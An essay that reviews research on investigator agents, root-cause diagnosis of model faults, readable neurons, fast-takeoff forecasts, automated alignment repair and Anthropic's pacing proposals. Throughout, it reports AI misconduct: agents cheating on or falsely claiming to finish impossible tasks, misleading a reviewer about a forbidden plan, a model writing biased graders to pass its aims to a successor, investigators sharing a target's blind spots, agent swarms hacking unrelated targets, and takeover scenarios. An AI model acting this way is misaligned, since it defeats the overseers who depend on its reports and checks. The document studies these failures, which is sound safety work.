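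### Marking an agent's answers

Haklay and colleagues raise a similar problem about how researchers score agents. They had their agent repeat six published studies in which people had worked out what the components of a small model did. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The agent seemed to do well, but it did no better overall than a model that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one step, so choosing its own experiments did not raise its score.

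The answers were also doubtful. Claude Opus 4.1, which ran the agent, could recite the findings of one of the published studies without doing any experiments, so it may have recalled them instead of discovering them. During the investigation, it never mentioned that it already knew them. Some of the human answers may also have been wrong. One study reported that a certain component attends to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous word received most of its attention in only 42% of cases.

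They tested whether the agent relied on memory by mixing shuffled results into the real ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent's accuracy fell sharply once α passed 0.7. An agent that only recited what it remembered would do equally well at any value of α, so this one was relying considerably on the evidence. Below 0.7, its accuracy barely changed, either because it remembered the answer or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

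The researchers also propose a check that needs no human answers. If an agent claims that two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's output. By this measure, the agent's groupings were better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. Haklay and colleagues present the check as a first step, and it works only for claims that components do the same job.

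Auditing games avoid much of this difficulty, because the researchers know what they planted and an agent can't have read about a new flaw. But Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and training data, so future agents may learn the answers during their own training. Researchers will have to keep planting new flaws or use unpublished ones.

### Explanations from random networks

An agent can also report a mechanism that doesn't exist. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They made so many comparisons that some were positive by chance, and they used the result to warn colleagues who did not correct for this.

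*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same problem in neural networks. The researchers replaced the trained weights of BERT, an older language model, with random ones and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A probe could still distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance. The network's random calculations preserved enough information about the words for the probe to learn the difference itself, even though the network had learned nothing about opinions. Other researchers have found seemingly meaningful sparse autoencoder features in random networks.

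Investigator agents are particularly prone to mistaking chance patterns for real ones, because they can run many analyses quickly and are usually instructed to find something. A fluent report on a chance pattern may be hard to distinguish from a report on a real one.

Researchers can guard against false findings by running the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, and trusting a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the real model. For probes, this check removed some false discoveries and made other effects look much smaller. Agents could run it routinely, since making a random copy takes little effort. To find out whether a fault came from post-training, an investigator could instead compare the finished model with an earlier checkpoint.

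*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats false positives as the easier half of the problem. The harder half is that several incompatible explanations may fit a model's behaviour equally well, and comparing the model with a random network can't distinguish between them. Large networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so switching one off may change nothing even if the model was using it. More targeted interventions can rule out some explanations, but more than one may remain.

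This matters less for finding a root cause than for understanding a mechanism. If developers remove a suspected set of training examples, retrain and find that the fault has gone, they have found something they can change, even if they were wrong about how the examples affected the activations. If a false explanation leads them to remove the wrong examples, they waste the time and compute of a retraining run, which still matters when the next training run is a few weeks away.

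### Planted flaws and natural ones

Most evidence about investigator agents comes from flaws that researchers planted through narrow extra training. This training changes a small part of what a model represents and leaves traces that are fairly easy to read. A fault that develops across thousands of ordinary training tasks may not leave such a concentrated trace. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own models.

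They partly answered it by planting each behaviour in several ways. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger secrecy training. On the hardest type, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The results for the hardest type are probably the better guide to real faults. The raw-text tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on document-trained models, presumably because a model trained on 40,000 descriptions of its own behaviour tends to repeat them. But a fault that developers haven't noticed is much more likely to come from training on examples of the bad behaviour, as with the rewarded "goblin" answers, than from training on documents that describe it.

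Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The researchers trained their models not to disclose their flaws, whereas Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that its targets were simulated, so an agent reading that transcript would have had plenty of evidence. It was harder to determine whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote and what in its training had caused it to write this, and auditing games don't test either of these very well.

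Tests on real faults would be more informative, but they lack a known cause to check an agent's answer against. A developer could provide one by keeping the results of a completed diagnosis secret and giving an agent the same model, data and tools its own team had. The half-translated examples that made Claude answer in Russian would have been a good test case before Anthropic published them.

### The dispute over readable neurons

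Developers often have to retrain or adapt sparse autoencoders before investigators can use them on a new model. In autumn 2026, researchers at the interpretability start-up Goodfire claimed that this step may be unnecessary because the model's own neurons are readable.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, the overlap of concepts that supposedly makes single neurons hard to interpret. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata, who had helped establish the superposition view, now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share.

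On this account, a neuron's extra meanings develop from its earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence of letters. Watching the neuron develop could reveal the connection between these meanings, which somebody who saw only the finished neuron might miss.

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. The change reflects better tools as well as newer models. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the exact percentages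 depend on what counts as one job.

A technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It reports that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time, and that short descriptions written by agents can predict when they will respond. In one model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts tested and setting the rest to zero raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%.

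*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. Its effect on the output, making the word "John" more likely, explains the link. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

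The essay also met strong objections. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises them from a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. The article also lists Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as unconvinced.

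Potts's charge fits the October essay better than the November papers, which contain experiments that others can check. Hilton's point is harder to answer. Describing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how millions of neurons together produce a decision to deceive someone, so people could identify a clear function for 90% of neurons and still understand almost nothing about how the model works.

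Readable neurons have a mixed record so far when judged by their usefulness on safety tasks, the standard that Nanda's team set in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text better than keyword searches but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Comparing a model's neurons before and after extra training also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, though these were again planted in open models.

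It is also uncertain how far the results extend to larger models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, notes that Goodfire's figures for sparsity came from a single model, and repeated the measurement on 23 open ones. For each token, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An investigator would therefore have more neurons to consider in a larger model, although agents could do much of that work. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a generally favourable comment, adds that nobody outside the companies knows whether the techniques work on closed models, but expects at least some of them to.

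Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire. Goodfire's commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the findings, especially since others have reproduced part of them.

If the claim holds, developers could start interpreting a new model as soon as it exists. Shone and Dunlap also found that extra training reuses the functions that neurons learned in pretraining. Descriptions written for a base model might therefore stay useful for several releases built on it, and only a new pretraining run would require a new set. This would save considerable work for companies that release a new version every month or two.

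A list of readable neurons would probably not have shortened the Mythos 5 investigation much. Anthropic could already read that model's activations, and the list would not by itself have revealed a cause in training.

### Which steps agents shorten

Agents already save the most time on searching. Anthropic's agents, for example, found three security incidents within a day. Agents can also propose hypotheses within hours, write tests to measure a fault, and label more features or neurons than any human team could. They can search training data for a suspected cause, but the evidence that they find the right one comes mainly from a single planted case.

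People still have to decide which of an agent's findings to believe and what they mean. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what the findings meant in the case of Mythos 5. An *AuditBench* agent submits up to ten guesses, of which at best one or two describe the planted behaviour, and this counts as a success on the benchmark. On a real model, someone would have to check all ten, and all of them might be wrong. The red-teaming agent's 60 conversations per model create similar work. Better agents should produce fewer false leads and could check each other's work, but Anthropic's 42% result suggests that agents in 2025 were poor at choosing between competing reports.

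Confirming a root cause also means waiting for a model to train. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that agents can choose the methods and data for a repair. But the training takes just as long no matter who planned it. Agents may even lengthen the queue for compute, because they produce more hypotheses that seem worth testing.

The effect on diagnosis time depends on how an investigation divides between these kinds of work. Let *a* be the days spent on work that agents can take over, *k* the factor by which they speed it up, and *w* the days spent waiting for people's decisions and for training. Then

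*d* = *a*/*k* + *w*

Anthropic has not published how the 47 days of its investigation were divided, but suppose, for illustration, that 30 were work that agents could speed up and 17 were waiting. Agents that worked ten times as fast would cut the total to 20 days, half the average time between the company's releases. Agents a hundred times as fast would save less than three more days. Past that point, developers could gain more time by reserving compute for test runs, or by assigning people in advance to judge the results, than by building faster agents.

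## What a fast takeoff would do to root-cause feedback

Investigator agents can shorten a diagnosis only so far. That limit may not matter much while training runs are months apart, but it would matter far more in a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within months or less. Most forecasters who expect a fast takeoff think it would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the next generation with little or no human help.

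The pessimistic argument about root-cause feedback in a fast takeoff has four premises:

1. AI systems that do most of the research will shorten training intervals.
2. Diagnosis times will shorten less.
3. The cause of a fault in one model may not operate in a much more capable successor.
4. A misaligned model that helps build its successor may pass the fault on.

If this is true, developers will make the fewest corrections per model just as models become most capable and their faults most dangerous. But the argument is much weaker if diagnosis speeds up as much as training does.

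### An example with shrinking intervals

Suppose the training interval starts at 24 weeks and halves with each new model, and somebody notices a new fault just after each run starts. The table compares a developer whose diagnoses always take 6 weeks with one whose diagnosis time also halves.

| Training interval | Diagnosis always takes 6 weeks | Diagnosis time halves too |
|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks | 18 weeks to spare | 6 weeks, with 18 to spare |
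| 12 weeks | 6 weeks to spare | 3 weeks, with 9 to spare |
| 6 weeks | Answer arrives as the next run starts | 1.5 weeks, with 4.5 to spare |
| 3 weeks | Two more runs have started | 0.75 weeks, with 2.25 to spare |

If each diagnosis always takes six weeks, the answers arrive well in time at first but too late by the end. A team that takes one case at a time could finish four cases in the 24-week interval, but only half a case in the 3-week one.

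If diagnosis time halves as well, the team still gets each answer a quarter of the way through the interval and finishes four cases per model. But the spare time shrinks from 18 weeks to just over 2, so the developer would also have to repair its data and graders faster.

The relative rates therefore decide the matter. If each new model divides the training interval *G* by *g* and the diagnosis time *d* by *h*, then after *n* models

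*d*/*G* = (*d*₀/*G*₀) × (*g*/*h*)ⁿ

where *d*₀ and *G*₀ are the starting values. Once the ratio reaches 1, every diagnosis misses at least one run. In the example it starts at 0.25, and *g* is 2. If diagnosis doesn't speed up at all, the ratio reaches 1 after two halvings. If *h* is 1.5, it takes five, and by then runs would be starting about every five days. Diagnosis could speed up noticeably more slowly than training and still keep ahead for most of a takeoff.

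### Forecasts and doubts

Intervals will shrink this much only if AI speeds up AI research far more than it does now. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before convinced several forecasters that this is about to happen.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave this less than a 4% chance by November. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without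 AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group reached its 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running, gives July or September 2027. Other simple extrapolations give late 2027 to mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when it keeps only the simulated histories that match the 1.7 figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's report, which covers one company, was the biggest single influence on the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the overall picture.

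In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

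Naam (2026), one of the serious sceptics of a fast takeoff, estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Better AI makes research easier, but each further improvement is harder to find, and on Naam's figures the growing difficulty outweighs the help from better AI. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's later estimate weakens that point slightly, though a doubled pace at one company is far from an explosion.

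Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then reconsidered. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If that compute grew to twice its usual trend, progress would be 1.24 times as fast even without extra help from AI.

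Tadepalli also doubts employees' reports of their own productivity. In informal polls at Anthropic, the reported speed-up reached 12x in October. Even a 7x speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest models. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x. But OpenAI asked them to compare the newest models with GPT-5.2, a capable model from December 2025, so the answer leaves out what AI already contributed by then.

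Tadepalli also objects that being superhuman at AI research doesn't make AI superhuman at everything else, which may need data available only from the outside world. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but it offers little reassurance about root-cause feedback, because AI that was superhuman only at AI research could still shorten training intervals.

A fast takeoff in 2027 is therefore a serious possibility, but the evidence for it is thin. The problem in the table doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Anthropic's 47-day investigation already took longer than the average gap between the company's releases, so Anthropic may be near the table's lower rows for faults that arise in post-training.

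### Fixed steps in diagnosis and in training

Agents speed up only part of a diagnosis, and the rest limits how much faster the whole can get, a rule known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. If agents did 75% of a 42-day diagnosis ten times faster, it would still take about 14 days. Even if they did that 75% instantly, the diagnosis would take 10.5 days, which would be too slow for a developer that starts a new run every ten days.

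The 75% figure is invented, and the remaining quarter could change. Anthropic suggests in *When AI builds itself* that organisations may get better at spotting and removing such bottlenecks. But a company in a race will probably tackle the bottlenecks that delay its next model before those that delay explaining the last model's faults.

Training has fixed steps too. The research organisation Forethought examined them in a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff driven by better algorithms rather than more chips. In March 2025, training a leading model took about three months, and a developer can't get the full benefit of a better training algorithm until it has used that algorithm to train a model.

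Forethought measures acceleration by how many times the efficiency of AI software must double before the pace of progress doubles. Its very rough estimate, once AI does all the research, is five, though the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Having to retrain models raises the estimate from five doublings to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. A developer can use each doubling either to train a more capable model in the same time or to train an equally capable one in half the time, and it must use one doubling on shorter training runs to double the overall pace.

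The delay is much larger if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one version of Forethought's simulation, software capabilities grow without limit after about 5 months if no retraining is necessary. With retraining, this takes 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under 10 months is unlikely unless developers have already shortened their runs or improvements that need no retraining are large.

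This partly answers the pessimistic argument. Long training runs give investigators time, and developers can shorten them only by giving up some potential capability. Shorter runs would also speed up diagnosis, because investigators have to wait for a test model to train before they can confirm the cause. An algorithm that halves the main run should also halve the test run, provided the developer reserves enough compute for it. Human judgement of the results is the step most likely to take as long as before.

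However, the improvements that need no retraining could make the interval between pretraining runs too long for safety. Forethought lists better prompting, better use of tools and cheaper ways to run a model, and perhaps fine-tuning. With these, a developer could make its AI far more capable while keeping the same pretrained network. Investigators might trace a fault to the pretraining data in plenty of time for the next pretraining run, but the fault would stay in an increasingly powerful system until then.

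### Repair without diagnosis

Developers may be able to skip diagnosis for many faults. Chen and colleagues built automated alignment researchers, agents that run on Claude Opus 4.8 and look for ways to train a fault out of another model. They tested the agents on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, using ten known failures, including deception, flattery, social bias and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

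For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the target for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result where all five agents could see and build on it. The program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and another agent blocked any that copied answers from a stronger model.

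The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

For example, a method that raised a score from 40% to 70% would close half the gap to 100%. The agents combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one benchmark got no credit for improving the others.

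The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, they closed 85% on average over several runs, while ideas from six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. The agents' best method beat the best human idea by only 20%. The agents also had an advantage because they tried about 150 methods per failure, while the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

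The repairs also worked on tests the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals (4.5 times for deception), and the gains held.

None of this required knowing the root cause. One of the four surveying agents read about why such failures arise in general, but no agent traced the target's fault to the target's training. If developers can repair a fault in two days without knowing where it came from, they can wait for an explanation or do without one. The source may still be in the training data, so the next model may need the same repair, but at this speed developers could repeat it.

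The approach requires a test for the fault. Nobody had been tracking biased reasoning closely across training runs before Anthropic's security incidents, so automated researchers would have had no score to improve. Investigators had to work out what was wrong with Mythos 5 before anyone could measure the fault. In a fast takeoff, developers could leave familiar faults to automated repair and save slower investigations for faults without a benchmark yet.

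A repair aimed only at a score can also do harm elsewhere. For all ten failures, the methods made the target worse at following instructions, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five cases. Each drop was within the model's margin of error, so the program accepted it, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a real successor would go through.

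They also expect that repair may improve more slowly than capability. An agent can try many ideas quickly when training takes half an hour and the benchmark is fixed. More serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on something for days, so each test of a repair would also take days.

### Results that are hard to check

How well AI can take over diagnosis depends partly on how easy it is to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes three kinds of work. Some work can be judged by a number, such as the speed of a program. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments eventually show who is right. In conceptual work, experiments and formal proofs help little, so people can only judge an argument by thinking it through.

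Much capabilities research aims to raise a measurable score, so developers can train AI to do it and see immediately whether it succeeds. Finding a root cause is closer to ordinary science, because retraining without the suspected cause can show whether an answer is right. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this kind of research, since people have a good record of judging it. Some diagnostic questions are more conceptual, such as whether Mythos 5 really believed its targets were simulated, and more computing power will not settle them.

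An agent's report that nothing is wrong is especially hard to check. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes asking an AI whether an analysis lacks anything important. The commenter can usually confirm a gap that the AI names, but has nothing to confirm if the AI says the analysis looks good. Developers face the same problem when an investigator agent finds no serious fault in a new model, and in a takeoff they would get many such reports and have little time for each.

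*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing but false evidence of safety without intending to deceive. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that people don't notice. Some would also be mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer would look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file with "scheming" in its name, and the model being tested could read that name.

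Agents also report success they have not achieved. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. An agent told to find a root cause could face a similarly impossible task if no single cause exists.

In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because a developer that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe will deploy it. Their argument is strongest for models that could do irreversible harm. Anthropic's mistaken first explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour stood for about six weeks and seems to have done little lasting damage. A similar mistake could do far more damage if the developer built several stronger models in that time.

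These difficulties affect capabilities research too, and Carlsmith takes some comfort from that. Companies want AI to do many kinds of hard-to-check work, so they will put great effort into making it reliable. But this effort might produce results too late in a takeoff to help. In the discussion of the essay, Carlsmith agrees that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. If so, diagnosis would speed up less than training even if developers cared about both equally.

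### Old causes and new models

A late diagnosis would still be useful if it applied to the models in training by then, which depends on the kind of cause. Half-translated training examples would mislead almost any language model, however capable. Other causes do harm only in models above a certain capability. For example, a loophole in a grader is harmless until a model can find it, and closing the loopholes that one model used won't close the new ones that its successor finds.

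More capable models may also have faults that earlier ones did not. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures are too minor in today's models to justify a benchmark but could be dangerous in future ones. According to Bowkis and colleagues, a misaligned model has more strategies available as it becomes more capable, so developers have more to test for with each new model. Developers could therefore fall behind even if they corrected every known cause.

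The transfer results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about a takeoff. The larger models in that experiment were still small by current standards. The methods that transferred were also repairs, and the same repair can work in two models whose faults have different causes. Nobody has published a test of whether a cause diagnosed in one model still operates in a far more capable successor.

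A fast takeoff may make the evidence itself less trustworthy. Answering a question about *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith said that superintelligence is a special problem partly because such systems could more easily distort the results of behavioural tests and tools that read a model's internals. Investigators might then see the cause they already knew from an earlier model and stop looking.

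Findings about how a type of training produces a type of fault should outlast findings about a particular dataset. But in a fast takeoff, AI researchers might change the training methods themselves within weeks, and even the general findings could go out of date.

### Faults that a successor inherits

A model can pass on a fault unintentionally, as happened when ChatGPT's goblin references spread into the training data for GPT-5.5. AI systems that do most of the research would also write the graders, tests and code for the next training run. A model prone to biased reasoning might write a grader that accepts the same biased reasoning. A model that wanted its successor to share its aims could deliberately write a grader that favors them and hide that it had done so.

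Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three scenarios for the future. In the first, AI progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the work while people still set the direction, which Anthropic thinks is where the evidence currently points. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and today's rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control. Anthropic suggests that the models might instead be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop. It adds that people may be unable to build the tools to tell which of these is happening.

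Whether faults compound depends on how much of a fault each generation passes on. Let *r*₀ be the share of a model's actions that show the fault, and *m* the factor by which this share changes from one generation to the next. After *n* generations

*r* = *r*₀ × *m*ⁿ

If *m* is below 1, the fault fades by itself. If *m* is 2 and the fault starts in 0.1% of actions, it appears in 3.2% after five generations. Five generations would take more than two years with training intervals of 24 weeks, and developers would have many chances to notice and correct the fault, but they would take only 15 weeks with intervals of 3 weeks.

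Nobody knows what *m* would be, and it would differ from fault to fault. At Anthropic, biased reasoning got worse between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, then improved in the next models. Both changes probably came more from what people put into the training than from anything the earlier models passed on. People still choose what goes into each training run, but Lifland and colleagues fear that this could change soon. They believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would be extremely dangerous.

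### When the investigator shares the fault

The developer's obvious defence is to have AI investigate each new model before that model helps build the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe this as a chain in which Agent *N* helps produce the evidence that Agent *N*+1 is safe, and Agent *N*+1 does the same for Agent *N*+2. The chain works only if the first agent is sound and each later assessment is correct.

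If the investigator has the same fault as its target, it may not recognise it. An investigator prone to biased reasoning might read a transcript in which another model excuses an attack as a simulation, and find the excuse convincing. Running more copies would not help much, since they would all tend to make the same mistake. Suppose that each of ten checks has a 30% chance of missing a certain fault. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

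0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. If all ten have the same blind spot, it is still 30%. Bowkis and colleagues fear that developers will count such evidence as if it were independent. Ten papers that each conclude a model is safe would look very reassuring, even if they all relied on one mistaken assumption.

The study of automated alignment researchers contains a mild case of this. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and then searched the records for cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and in eight an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. No reported result depended on cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning. It warns that future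 models might not.

Weaker models might make safer investigators, because people have had longer to study older models and less capable ones are less able to carry out a hidden plan. Chen and colleagues tested a similar approach to repair by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap across all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

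This result is promising, but the two models were close in ability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158. In a fast takeoff, a trusted model could soon be several generations behind the model it had to examine.

An older model can also have the same fault. Most older Claude models scored worse for biased reasoning than Mythos 5 did, so they would have been a poor choice to investigate that bias. A model from another company would probably be more independent, although companies train on much of the same internet text and use similar methods. Developers are also unlikely to give a competitor's model access to their weights and training data, which an investigator needs to find a root cause.

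Some checks don't require trust in the investigator. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging research by its content and judging it by the process that produced it. When nobody can be sure of the process, the research has to be judged by its content alone. A developer can test the investigator in auditing games, and keep test data where agents can't reach it, as Chen and colleagues did. The developer can also retrain the model without the suspected cause and then measure the fault with a test the investigator did not write, which an investigator with a hidden fault of its own could not easily fake.

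These checks take time and compute, and a developer that trains a new model every three weeks will be tempted to skip them. Even if AI can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, developers might not give it enough time, compute or staff to finish. Carlsmith considers this kind of failure extremely serious and has no clever answer to it. He therefore thinks that slowing the growth of AI capabilities would remain extremely important even if automating alignment research succeeds.

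## What deliberate delay would buy

A developer that can't speed up diagnosis any further can still slow development. Amodei called for this on 12 September 2026, three days after Anthropic published its full assessment of the Claude incidents. He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two things had changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

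Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow AI down in 2023, when people were already proposing it, because researchers could not have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive and cheat to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

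The Mythos 5 investigation supports the comparison with 2023. Researchers learned how a model explains away evidence over hundreds of actions, which they could not have studied in a model that managed only a few minutes of work. But by the same reasoning, researchers probably can't learn much from today's models about faults that will appear only in far more capable ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, argues that extra time is worth most late in a takeoff, when the risk is higher and AI can help more with safety research.

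### Anthropic's steps and the proposed law

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will extend the delay if its safety and security work has not progressed enough by then. Its smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei expects this to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

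Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can still use it (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*), so they can start investigating it at once.

Amodei wants a law that would impose a longer wait on all frontier companies for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors.

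### How much later dangerous AI would arrive

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of each measure. The model's two milestones are a superhuman AI researcher and a later system that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
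| 14-day wait, kept up throughout a takeoff | About 2 weeks for the AI researcher, 4 weeks for the later system |
| 60–90 day wait, kept up throughout a takeoff | About 2 months for the AI researcher, 3.5–5 months for the later system |

These figures are midpoints of wide ranges. The last row is also based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland thinks the first row is slightly too low.

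Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The similar results are a check on the calculations but don't make the model more reliable.

The effects are small because the company carries on its research with the best model it already has, which is only slightly worse than the new one. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a new model arrives *D* days late and would have made research *s* times as fast as the old one does. Once it arrives, the company needs some time to catch up with where it would have been, and it ends up behind by

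delay = *D* × (1 − 1/*s*)

A 42-day delay sets the company back by about 2 days if the new model would have made research 5% faster, and by 21 days if it would have doubled the speed of research. These figures leave out the improvements the company can make to the postponed run while it waits, which would reduce the loss.

A wait has a larger effect than a single late run because it applies again to each new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts improving itself. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, and by the formula above they would set the company back 42 days if each generation doubled the speed of research. The formula also explains why the AI Futures Project expects waits to do most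 in a fast takeoff, when each new model speeds up research the most. People who doubt that a fast takeoff will happen can therefore accept a waiting period without expecting to lose much time.

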